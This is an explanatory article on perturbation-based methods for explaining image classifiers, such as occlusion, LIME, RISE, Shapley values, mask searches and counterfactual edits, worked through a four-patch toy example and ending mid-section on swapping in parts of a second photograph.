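# Perturbation-based explanations of image classifiers and the limits of searching over edits

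## What an explanation by editing an image claims

Perturbation-based methods try to find out why an image classifier gave a picture its label by changing part of the picture, running the classifier again and comparing the two outputs. Some methods hide one region at a time and record how far the score for the original label falls. Others edit the picture until the label changes, or cut it down to a small region that still gets the same label. Most need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work on systems whose owners keep the inner workings secret.

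### What goes into a classifier and what comes out

An image classifier gives an image one label from a fixed list, such as the list of cat, dog, hat and mug in course notes from Seoul National University. It receives the image as an array of numbers. A lecture from Stanford CS231n (2025) uses the example of a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 3,072 numbers because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The classifier in that lecture outputs ten scores, one for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

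Raw scores can be any numbers. Many networks end with a step called softmax, which slides on MIT OpenCourseWare describe as turning arbitrary numbers into probabilities. Because probabilities sum to one, "bird" can lose probability merely because the raw score of "aeroplane" went up. Anyone who reports that a score fell therefore has to state whether it was a raw score or a probability.

A classifier computes its output from the input using weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the simplest classifier, each class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so ten classes and 3,072 inputs give 30,720 weights, which anyone can print out. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) point out in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* that these weights are the same for every picture, so they do not show which part of a given picture mattered. Multiplying each weight by its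 pixel value gives numbers specific to that picture, and their meaning is clear because they add up to the class score.

In a deep network the contributions no longer add up like this, because the effect of one pixel depends on the values of many others across many layers. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe the difficulty as retracing how the layers interpret the pixel data. The intermediate values are little help because, according to Du, Liu and Hu's *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018), people usually cannot interpret what a deep network has learned to compute there.

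### Features, masks and fills

A feature is the unit of the image used in an explanation. It may be a pixel, a square patch, an irregular segment, or a cell of a feature map, which is a grid of numbers computed by an inner layer of the network. An edit changes chosen features and leaves the rest unchanged. The mask records whether each feature is kept (usually 1) or changed (usually 0).

An ordinary classifier accepts only complete arrays, and an array has no value that means "nothing here". An edit must therefore replace the features it removes with other values, called the fill. The fill can be grey, black, blur, noise, generated content or a piece of another image.

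The original image is x, and z is an image made entirely of fill. In the edited image (x_S; z_rest), the features in the set S keep their values from x and all the others take their values from z. If x is a photograph of a bird, z is plain grey and S covers the head, then (x_S; z_rest) is the bird's head on a grey background. The score of the class in question for the edited image is f(x_S; z_rest). This notation is close to that of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of methods that give each feature an importance score, a number for how much the feature contributes to the prediction.

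A mask can also replace a pixel partially. Fong and Vedaldi let the mask take any value m between 0 and 1 at each pixel, and the edited pixel is m times the original plus (1 − m) times the fill. They use an average colour or random noise as the fill, or they blur the image itself.

The claim that the beak matters leaves out how its effect was measured. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 explanation methods and found that each is defined by three choices: how it removes features, which model output it observes, and how it summarizes the results. These choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to build more than 60 new methods. Two people can therefore both report that they "removed the beak" and have measured quite different things.

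### An image of four patches

Suppose a toy classifier labels an image of four patches "bird" exactly when patches 1 and 2 are both visible or patch 3 is visible. Patches 1 and 2 might show a wing and a tail, patch 3 a head, and patch 4 some sky, which is irrelevant to the label. The score f is 1 when the classifier gives the label "bird" and 0 otherwise. Assume also that the fill used to hide a patch adds nothing of its own. Then f(x) = 1 for the image x with every patch visible, and f(z) = 0 for the image z with every patch hidden.

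Each patch is either visible or hidden, so there are 2⁴ = 16 versions of the image, counting the original. The classifier labels ten of them "bird". These are the eight in which patch 3 is visible and the two in which patches 1 and 2 are visible but patch 3 is hidden.

The either-or in this rule also occurs in real pictures. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) imagine a photograph that a classifier labels "cat". The ears and nose might be enough for the label, and so might the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Chockler and Halpern accept each of these combinations as a separate explanation.

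### Claims about the edit, the content and the computation

Because a heat map or highlighted region comes without a written explanation, readers may interpret it as any of three claims.

An edit claim is that applying a particular mask and fill to an image changed the classifier's score by a particular amount. Anyone with access to the classifier can check this by repeating the runs with and without the edit. A content claim is that the decision would have changed if a particular part of the scene had been different. A computation claim is that the network uses a particular part of the image to produce its output.

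In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the edit claim holds but the content claim does not. GoogLeNet, an object-recognition network, correctly and confidently classified a photograph of a pole and some sky. Fong and Vedaldi then ran an automatic search for a small mask, filled with a constant colour, that would lower the network's top five class scores. The search returned a mask that put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky and left the pole in place, although one would expect the mask to cover the pole. GoogLeNet no longer classified the edited image correctly.

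The edit claim about this mask is true. Anyone who paints those marks into that sky will see the correct label disappear. The content claim would be that the network recognised the scene by its sky, so that on a cloudier day it would have got the answer wrong. Nothing in the experiment supports that, and Fong and Vedaldi give a good reason to think it false: the marks exploit quirks of the network, on images that it would almost never meet in normal use. (Why fills can have such effects is a large subject of its own.)

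Editing pixels also differs from changing the scene they depict. Chockler and colleagues note that classifiers work on data, "not over what the image represents", and that covering some pixels leaves the others unchanged. They use this point to defend editing pixels independently, and the defence is sound for claims about edits. But removing a real bird from a branch would also remove its shadow and reveal the leaves behind it, while covering it with a grey rectangle would do neither. A claim about the image's content therefore needs an argument that the edited image resembles what the camera would have recorded had the scene itself changed.

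Some readers go further and draw conclusions about the world outside the classifier. Sarpong and Commey report finding published applied papers that call one feature more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard method supports such a claim without strong extra assumptions about how the data came about.

Claims about a network's computation fail for another reason. Fong and Vedaldi distinguish what a network has learned to do from how it does it, and they concentrate on the "what". Edits are evidence of how a network works only if the same behaviour always comes from the same mechanism. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that much of the research on explaining language-processing systems relies on this assumption. They state it, without endorsing it, as the claim that two models make the same predictions if and only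 if they use the same reasoning process.

The four-patch classifier can be written as two programs that give the same label on all 16 versions of the image but read different patches of the original. The first program checks patch 3 and gives the label "bird" if it is visible. If it is not, the program checks whether patches 1 and 2 are both visible. The second program checks that patch 1 or patch 3 is visible and then that patch 2 or patch 3 is visible, reading each pair from left to right and stopping at the first visible patch. These rules are logically equivalent, so no edit in the set can distinguish the programs. On the original image, however, the first program reads only patch 3, while the second reads patches 1 and 2 and never reaches patch 3.

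Many methods cannot detect the difference, even in principle. Sarpong and Commey list a property called implementation invariance, which requires a method to give the same importance scores to any two networks that compute the same function. According to them, hiding regions one by one has this property. A method with this property cannot give a correct account of both programs, although the property is sensible in a description of behaviour.

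### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if its statement about the classifier is true, and plausible if it looks sensible to people. Jacovi and Goldberg use slightly narrower definitions, in which a faithful explanation accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, making it a computation claim, and a plausible one convinces its readers. Under the wider definition above, an edit claim can also be faithful, whatever happens inside the network. The mask in the sky is a faithful edit claim that nobody would find plausible.

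A convincing but false explanation is more dangerous than an accurate but unconvincing one. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of it. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not have needed it. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, even though the highlights would misrepresent what the system relied on.

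Sarpong and Commey object to the tendency to judge a heat map by comparing it with a box that a person has drawn around the object. They argue that this confuses whether the heat map looks plausible with whether it shows what the network relies on. If the network relies on something outside the box, a heat map that fills the box perfectly is plausible but incorrect.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, because every explanation simplifies the reasoning it describes and so loses information. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness, which is reasonable for claims about a model's computation. But a claim about a single edit is either true or false, because it describes only the model's outputs before and after the edit.

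### Definitions of faithfulness that disagree

Researchers agree that a faithful explanation is accurate, but they disagree about what it must describe accurately. Sarpong and Commey call the published definitions of faithfulness "inequivalent" and list three kinds.

The first is perturbation response, which usually consists of two measures from work on text. Let S be the set of features that an explanation marks as important. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when an edit removes S and keeps everything else, and it should be large. Sufficiency is f(x) − f(x_S; z_rest), the fall when only S remains, and despite its name it should be small. Functional faithfulness requires the importance scores of all the features to add up to f(x) − f(z). Causal faithfulness is Sarpong and Commey's name for Jacovi and Goldberg's notion that an explanation should reflect the model's reasoning process.

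In the four-patch image, f(x) − f(z) is 1. Suppose an explanation gives patch 4 an importance score of 1 and the other patches 0. The scores sum to 1 as required, so the explanation counts as functionally faithful, even though patch 4 never affects the output. Perturbation response reveals the mistake, because patch 4 alone does not produce the label "bird" and removing it does not change the label.

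If we assign the whole 1 to patch 3, the sum is again correct. Sufficiency is perfect because patch 3 alone keeps the label. Comprehensiveness is as bad as it can be because patches 1 and 2 keep the label when patch 3 is removed. The explanation is causally faithful to the program that reads only patch 3, but not to the one that never reads it.

Two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with an invented model that has four features and scores 20 when all are present. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they use infidelity, the average squared difference between the score change an explanation predicts for an edit and the actual change. They calculate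 infidelity over the four single removals, and the set S contains the two features with the highest importance scores.

| Importance scores of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best in one column. The explanation in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet the two features it ranks highest score only 1 out of 20 by themselves. Adding a feature never lowers the score in this example, so erratic model behavior doesn't explain this result.

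Shanklin and colleagues attribute the problem to ambiguity in what the explanations mean. A highlighted region can mean that the prediction depends on these features or that these features are enough for it. A list of importance scores can be a prediction of each edit's effect or only a ranking. They conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement whose details should depend on the explanation's purpose. This is persuasive for claims about edits, but it doesn't resolve claims about the model's computation, because the framework admits only measures that compare the model's scores on different inputs. Shanklin and colleagues mention a rival view, that an explanation is faithful when the model uses it internally to compute the prediction.

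Sixteen versions of a four-patch image can be tested one by one. Can a search over the edits of a real photograph ever be complete? If so, would it be enough to find the features the classifier relies on, even though somebody first had to choose which edits to consider?

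## Scoring image regions by hiding them

A photograph allows too many masks to test them all, so methods that score regions test a selection and combine the classifier's outputs into one importance score per region. The methods differ in which masks they select and how they combine the outputs, so a region can look important under one method and unimportant under another, even when the classifier and the fill stay the same.

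From here on, v(S) stands for f(x_S; z_rest), the score when the features in the set S are visible and fill covers the rest. D is the set of all features, so v(D) is the score of the original image and v(∅) is the score of the fill alone. For the four-patch image, v(S) is 1 if S contains patch 3 or both patch 1 and patch 2, and 0 otherwise.

### Hiding one region at a time

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture, ran the network at every position, and mapped both the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball still visible,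 the label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active feature map in a late layer responded to lettering on the car, but covering the wheel affected the classification most, so a strong response inside the network does not reliably predict the effect of an edit.

This method is now known as occlusion. The importance score of region i is

v(D) − v(D without i),

which is the fall in the score when fill hides region i and everything else stays in place. Occlusion needs one run for the original image and one for each position of the square. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, a 2025 paper that uses several older methods as test cases, has a window of 16 by 16 pixels that moves 8 pixels at a time. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 27 positions in each direction and 729 runs.

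Because such windows overlap, each pixel receives several results. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives one way to combine them. For each window, the algorithm computes the relative fall in the score and adds it to every pixel that the window hid. Finally, it divides the map by its total. This division removes the size of the effect, so a map built from falls of 1% can look identical to one built from falls of 90%.

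The size of the square is a compromise. The appendix of *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper mainly about a different technique, compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settles on 35 as a good balance between sharp results and a smooth appearance. This choice is based on how the map looks, not on whether it is faithful. Larger squares also require less computation. Hiding every pixel of a 224 by 224 image separately would take about 50,000 runs, while using blocks of 10 by 10 pixels, one of the common sizes mentioned in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), would take about 500.

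Some regions have negative scores, which means that hiding them raised the classifier's score for the class being explained. *Grad-CAM* suggests that such regions may contain evidence for a competing class. If the classifier's score is a probability, it can also rise just because another class's probability fell.

In the four-patch image, occlusion gives every patch a score of 0. If fill hides patch 1 or patch 2, patch 3 keeps the label. If fill hides patch 3, patches 1 and 2 keep it. Hiding patch 4 never matters. The final division in the 2023 algorithm would therefore be 0 divided by 0. Each zero is a true edit claim about one patch, but a reader who concludes that the classifier uses none of the patches would be wrong, and could not tell this from the scores alone.

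### Fitting a straight line to random masks

Hiding several regions at once gets around this problem. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME first cuts the image into superpixels, which are connected segments of similar pixels. It then draws random masks, greys out the segments that each mask removes, and runs the classifier on every edited image. Finally it fits a linear model to the results, choosing the numbers b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on that minimise

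Σ π(S) · (v(S) − b₀ − Σ bᵢ)²,

where the outer sum runs over the sampled masks and the inner one over the segments visible in S. The weight π(S) is larger for edited images that are closer to the original. The importance score of segment i is bᵢ, the amount that the segment adds to the score in this straight-line approximation. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues retain only a fixed number of segments, ten in their image example.

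The user chooses the number of runs. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in a timing test on a simpler classifier. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took them about ten minutes in 2016. They name two weaknesses of the method. Hiding segments cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because no choice of segments can express the sepia tone. If the classifier's behaviour is far from linear even close to the original image, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. The user can detect this second problem by measuring how well the fitted model predicts the sampled outputs.

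The four-patch image shows such a misfit. Fitting the model to all 16 masks with equal weights gives b₀ = 0 and scores of 1/4 each for patches 1 and 2, 3/4 for patch 3 and 0 for patch 4. This ranking is sensible, but the model predicts 1.25 for the original image and only 1/2 for an image showing just patches 1 and 2, when the actual score of both images is 1.

LIME's scores depend on the weights as well as the masks. Covert and colleagues proved that if the weight π(S) is nonzero only for the original image and images with a single feature hidden, the linear fit returns the occlusion scores, which here are all 0. With equal weights on all masks, it returns the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from the 1960s. For a patch, this is the average score of all images in which the patch is visible minus the average score of all those in which it is hidden. Readers therefore need to know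 the weights to tell what the numbers in a LIME heat map measure.

### Averaging the score while a region is visible

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dropped the linear model. Their method, randomized input sampling for explanation, gives a pixel the average score of the randomly masked images in which that pixel is visible. With N masks, the estimate for pixel i is

(1 / pN) · Σ v(Sₙ) · mₙ(i),

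where mₙ(i) is 1 if mask n leaves the pixel visible and 0 if not, and p is the probability that it does.

RISE makes each mask from a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells. It keeps each cell with probability 1/2, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with gradual transitions between cells, and shifts it by a random number of pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues chose this design because masking pixels independently can cause erratic jumps in the score, and because a coarse grid allows far fewer different masks, so a sample of them gives a better estimate. They used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two convolutional networks, which detect patterns by applying small filters across the image. RISE needs only the model's outputs, and the runs are independent, so a user with enough hardware can do them all at once.

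One RISE example shows why running a classifier thousands of times can be worthwhile. ResNet50 reported a cow in a photograph that contained only sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

Patch 3 of the four-patch image scores 1, because the label is always "bird" when patch 3 is visible. When patch 1 is visible, patch 3 is also visible half the time, and the label is "bird". Another quarter of the time, patch 3 is hidden but patch 2 is visible, and the label is still "bird". Patch 1 therefore scores 3/4, and so does patch 2 by the same reasoning. Patch 4 scores 5/8, although it is only sky and never affects the label.

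The sky's score of 5/8 is the average over all 16 versions of the image, ten of which get the label "bird". RISE averages the classifier's score while a patch is visible. Covert and colleagues point out that it ignores the score while the patch is hidden, which the Banzhaf value subtracts. When every patch is visible half the time, a RISE score equals the overall average plus half the Banzhaf value. The two methods therefore rank the patches identically, but RISE gives an irrelevant patch the overall average instead of zero, so a patch with no effect can still have a high score.

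That level also depends on how often the masks leave each patch visible. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* uses 6,000 RISE masks in which each cell has only a 0.1 probability of being visible. With that probability in our example, patch 3 would still score 1, but patches 1 and 2 would fall to 0.19 and the sky to about 0.11.

Sampling adds noise to the scores. With 100 masks, the estimate for the sky has a standard deviation of about 0.09, not much less than the gap of 0.125 between the true scores of patches 1 and 4. With 4,000 masks, the standard deviation falls to about 0.015. Petsiuk and colleagues show some maps with speckled backgrounds and attribute the speckle to sampling error, especially in images with objects of different sizes.

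### Sharing out the score

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to images, the players are the features and the payoff is v(D) − v(∅). Suppose that the patches appear one at a time in random order, and that each patch gets credit for the change in the score at the moment it appears. A patch's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With d features, this is

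φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S with i) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

Revealing patch 3 raises the score from 0 to 1 unless patches 1 and 2 are both already visible. Patch 3 comes last of the three in one third of all orders, so its value is 2/3. Revealing patch 1 raises the score only if patch 2 is already visible and patch 3 is not. This happens only in the order 2, 1, 3, which is one of six possible orders for these patches, so patch 1 has a value of 1/6. Patch 2 has the same value by the same reasoning. Patch 4 never changes the score, so its value is 0. The values add up to 1, the difference between the scores of the original image and the fill.

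In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argued for preferring these numbers. They required three properties of any method that approximates a prediction by a sum of feature scores. The scores plus a baseline must add up to the actual output. A feature that is missing from the original must score 0. And if a classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are visible, the feature's score must not fall. Only Shapley values satisfy all three. The equally weighted LIME fit above violates the first, since it predicts 1.25 instead of 1.

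The argument shows how to divide v among the features, but not whether v is the right quantity to use. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the classifier's expected output given the values of the visible features, S. Replacing each hidden feature with its average value gives the same number only if the features are independent and the classifier is linear. Neither condition holds here, because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually resemble each other and deep networks are not linear. A Shapley value computed with grey fill is therefore a feature's fair share of the classifier's score on partly grey images, rather than of the expected output that Lundberg and Lee defined.

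An exact calculation generally needs all 2^d masks. One shortcut is to sample random orders, which takes d + 1 runs per order. Another is Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which uses LIME's linear fit with weights chosen so that the coefficients are the Shapley values. With four patches, images that show one or three patches get a weight of 1/4, and those that show two get 1/8. The original and the fully hidden image get infinite weight, so the linear model must fit them exactly. Lundberg and Lee report that Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs than sampling orders for similar accuracy.

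### Searching for one good mask

Fong and Vedaldi search for a single mask instead of averaging over many. In what they call the deletion game, the mask should edit as little as possible while lowering the score as much as possible, so they minimise

λ · Σ (1 − m(u)) + f(edited image),

where m(u) is 1 at a pixel u that stays as it was, and λ sets the price of editing. In the preservation game, the mask should keep as little as possible while the score stays high. Since mask values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, an algorithm can calculate in which direction to change each of them, take a small step, and repeat. They used 300 steps, each with a run of the network and a backward pass to obtain the gradient. The method therefore needs access to the network's inner workings, which the others do not.

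An unrestricted search can return masks like the marks in the sky in the earlier example. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi search for a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalise jagged shapes, and shift the mask by a few random pixels at each step so that it cannot depend on exact positions. Their mask for a photograph of a truck covered mainly its upper half, and blurring a box placed there lowered the score for "truck" considerably. Another method's heat map had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring a box there raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850.

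A mask value measures how strongly the search edited a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes. It also depends on λ, and there is no natural way to weigh a fall in the score against a number of pixels. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) therefore fix the area of the mask. For a given share of the image, say 10%, they look for the smooth mask of that area that keeps the score highest while the rest of the image is blurred. To enforce the area, they sort all the mask values and penalise any difference from a list in which 90% of the values are 0 and 10% are 1.

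Fong and colleagues repeat this for six areas between 5% and 80% of the image and report the smallest one at which the score reaches that of the original. Each mask takes 1,600 steps, or 9,600 for all six. In one of their examples, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. They say that an extremal mask characterises a whole family of edits, because no smaller mask reaches the same score. That follows if the search has found the best mask of each area, but a search that moves in small steps can stop at a mask that is only better than its neighbours. The search also skips the areas between the six, so if it reports a mask at 20%, a mask at 12% could also reach the original score.

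If we allow only all-or-nothing masks in the four-patch image, the deletion game has two equally good answers for any λ below 1/2. We can hide patches 1 and 3, or patches 2 and 3. A search returns only one of these and doesn't show that the other exists. For any λ above 1/2, the best choice is to hide nothing. The preservation game keeps only patch 3, so its explanation omits the wing and the tail. If the area is fixed at half the image, four masks tie for the best score, and one of them consists of patch 3 and the sky.

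### Redundancy and interaction

| Method | Patches 1 and 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | How far does the score fall if only this patch disappears? |
| Showing one patch alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | How far does the score rise if only this patch appears? |
| LIME, all masks weighted equally | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | How much does this patch add in the best straight-line approximation? |
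| RISE, patches visible half the time | 3/4 | 1 | 5/8 | What is the average score while this patch is visible? |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 | How much does this patch add on average when patches appear in random order? |

Every row is correct, and no sampling error is involved. The rows disagree because the patches interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on which others are visible. For two patches i and j and a set S of other visible patches, the interaction is

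v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

If patch 3 is hidden, the interaction of patches 1 and 2 is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because neither has an effect without the other. If patch 3 is visible, their interaction drops to 0. If patch 2 is visible, the interaction of patches 1 and 3 is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either makes the other redundant.

Occlusion works poorly when features are redundant. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to correlated features that matter a great deal together. Photographs contain many groups of such features. Chockler and Halpern imagined a cat picture in which several separate groups of body parts were each enough for the label, so hiding any one group would not change the label.

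Hiding patches in pairs would solve the problem in our example, because two of the six pairs, patches 1 and 3 and patches 2 and 3, remove the label. An image cut into 49 segments has 1,176 pairs, which is still few enough to test, but it has 18,424 triples. Nobody knows in advance how many redundant copies of the evidence an image contains.

Averaging over many masks reveals redundant features, but it combines a feature's effects under different masks into one number. For example, a second classifier that scores an image by adding 1/6 for patch 1, 1/6 for patch 2 and 2/3 for patch 3 has the same Shapley values as the first. Yet hiding patch 3 lowers the second classifier's score from 1 to 1/3 and leaves the first's unchanged. The effect of hiding a particular region therefore can't be read off its Shapley value and has to be measured by running that edit.

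### What accounts for the performance of RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues reported that RISE beat both LIME and sliding-window occlusion. They removed pixels in the order of importance given by each method's map and averaged the probability of the original label as they went, so a lower score means that the map ranked influential pixels higher. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122 and occlusion 0.142. They attributed LIME's weaker maps to its superpixels. But RISE also tested far more altered images: 8,000 masks, compared with 1,000 samples for LIME and 441 window positions for occlusion, which moved a 64-pixel window across a 224-pixel image in steps of 8.

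To separate these influences, Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, recombined parts of the methods. They varied how to divide the image (a 7 by 7 grid, or about 49 superpixels), how to choose the masks, how many to use, which formula turns the outputs into scores, and whether to score each segment or each pixel. Scoring each pixel relies on soft-edged masks like those of RISE, so a pixel near the border of a segment receives a blend of the scores of the segments around it. They tested more than 300 combinations on three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) with 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class. The experiment took nearly a billion runs.

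Their measure of quality hides pixels in ten steps, once starting with the least important and once starting with the most important. The score is the average probability of the original label in the first run minus the average in the second, so higher is better. The table gives averages in per cent. "Average fall" is the original score minus the average score while a segment is hidden.

| Masks | Average fall | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
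|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one segment at a time (at most 50 runs) | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Show one segment at a time (at most 50 runs) | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| 50 random masks | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400 random masks | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 random masks | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

With thousands of masks, the formulas differ by less than two points, and RISE's formula has no advantage over LIME's when both use the same masks. How the image is divided matters somewhat more. With the RISE formula, switching from grid squares to superpixels raised the average from 15.9 to 18.0, and then giving each pixel its own score raised it to 18.8. On the grid, scoring each pixel raised the average from 15.9 to 17.6. So Petsiuk and colleagues were probably wrong to blame the superpixels, which did better than squares in this experiment. The soft-edged masks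 do deserve some of the credit.

The number and choice of masks have the largest effect in the table. Going from 50 random masks to several thousand raised RISE's score by almost ten points. Kernel SHAP's usual order, which starts with masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything, did badly. Even with thousands of masks, the SHAP formula reached only 18.8 with this order, against 24.0 with random masks. The formula can also lower the score. With 50 masks, the two linear fits dropped to 6.8, probably because a linear model of 49 segments has 50 parameters and can fit the noise perfectly.

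These results concern three old networks and one measure. Both the explanations and the test replace pixels with an average colour, so some of the agreement may come from using similar edits in both. Pihlgren and Främling add that nobody knows whether maps with higher values are more useful to people.

### Current use and vision transformers

Occlusion, LIME, RISE and Shapley values are still used, often as baselines for newer methods. *HiLRP* (2026) calls perturbation methods the most portable family, since they need only the model's output, but also the one that requires the most computation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE with 4,000 masks as a control. If a method built for a particular network does no better than RISE, it has gained nothing from access to the network's interior. Computation is a bigger problem in medicine, because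 tissue slides can be enormous. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends using coarser masks and running many masked images in parallel.

Many of today's classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch becomes a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The tokens then exchange information through a mechanism called attention, which works with any number of tokens. A patch can therefore be removed without putting anything in its place, which earlier networks did not allow. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) drops the tokens of the hidden regions after the network has recorded their positions. If a region covers only part of a patch, it drops the whole token, so the edit removes slightly more than intended. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision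 Transformers* (2022) keeps all the tokens but blocks attention to the hidden ones, which gives the same output when the network computes its prediction from a special class token.

Researchers have since applied the older scoring methods to tokens instead of pixels. The pathology review describes Transformer Input Sampling, a version of RISE that samples tokens. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) applies LIME and Kernel SHAP to the tokens of an image-generating model that is also used as a classifier. The formulas stay the same, except that v(S) is now the score of an incomplete set of tokens rather than a partly covered image.

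Other methods try to avoid the repeated runs. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) studies models that take both images and text, and trains a second network, Seq2SHAP, to predict the Shapley value of every token. Seq2SHAP learns to reproduce Kernel SHAP estimates, which are calculated from the original model's outputs on each training example under a set of random attention masks. It can then score new examples without another round of masking. Because Seq2SHAP only predicts the estimates, its scores can be wrong even where the estimates would be right.

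A method that works on one kind of network may not work on another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods, including occlusion, RISE and LIME, on one convolutional network and seven transformer-based ones, using 1,000 images. It ranked the methods on each network by how often the highest point of the heat map fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between the rankings on two networks was only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Occlusion hit the box in 95% of images on ResNet-50 but in 66% on a transformer called MaxViT-S, where a random point would have hit it about 61% of the time. This test checks whether a map highlights the object, which may not be what the network relied on.

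Their test of stability is easier to interpret. They made small changes to each image and measured how much the heat map changed. On all eight networks, RISE was more stable than occlusion, and occlusion was more stable than LIME. The measured change ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 for RISE and from 1.27 to 3.18 for LIME.

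## Editing an image until the predicted class changes

An importance score sums up how a classifier responds to many edits. Other methods report a single edited image that gets a different label from the original. A doctor might compare a scan that a classifier labels "healthy" with a slightly altered copy that it labels "tumour", and take the difference between them as the reason for the first label. Researchers call the altered copy a counterfactual explanation because it shows what the classifier would have predicted if the image had been different.

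### Flipping edits

A flipping edit is one that changes the predicted class. Some searches accept any new class, while others require a particular one, called the target class. Choosing a target allows more specific questions, such as why the classifier labelled a bird a crested auklet rather than a red-faced cormorant.

Researchers look for small flipping edits because replacing the whole photograph with a picture of something else also changes the predicted class, but doesn't explain the original prediction. The minimum-edit problem is to find a flipping edit that changes as few features as possible.

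In the four-patch image, hiding the head (patch 3) together with either the wing (patch 1) or the tail (patch 2) removes the label "bird". These two flipping edits, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, are subset-minimal because restoring either patch in a pair brings the label back. In this image, they are also the smallest flipping edits. Together, they show that the head matters in both cases and that the classifier needs both the wing and the tail when the head is hidden. Someone who sees only {1, 3} may wrongly conclude that the tail is irrelevant.

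Whether an edit changes the predicted class depends on what replaces the original pixels. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find harbour seals in aerial photographs. They then edited segments in and around each seal, starting with the most important, until the network no longer detected it. Covering the segments stopped detection in 97.33% of cases, replacing them with noise in 80.00%, and blurring them in 21.33%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the network relies on body contours, which survive blurring, but they warn that the edits may also have disrupted detection by making the images unfamiliar to the network.

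### Swapping in pieces of a second photograph

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) replace parts of an image with parts of a real photograph of the target class. Given a query image that the classifier labels c and a photograph that it labels c′, they look for the fewest parts of the photograph that would change the query image's label to c′.

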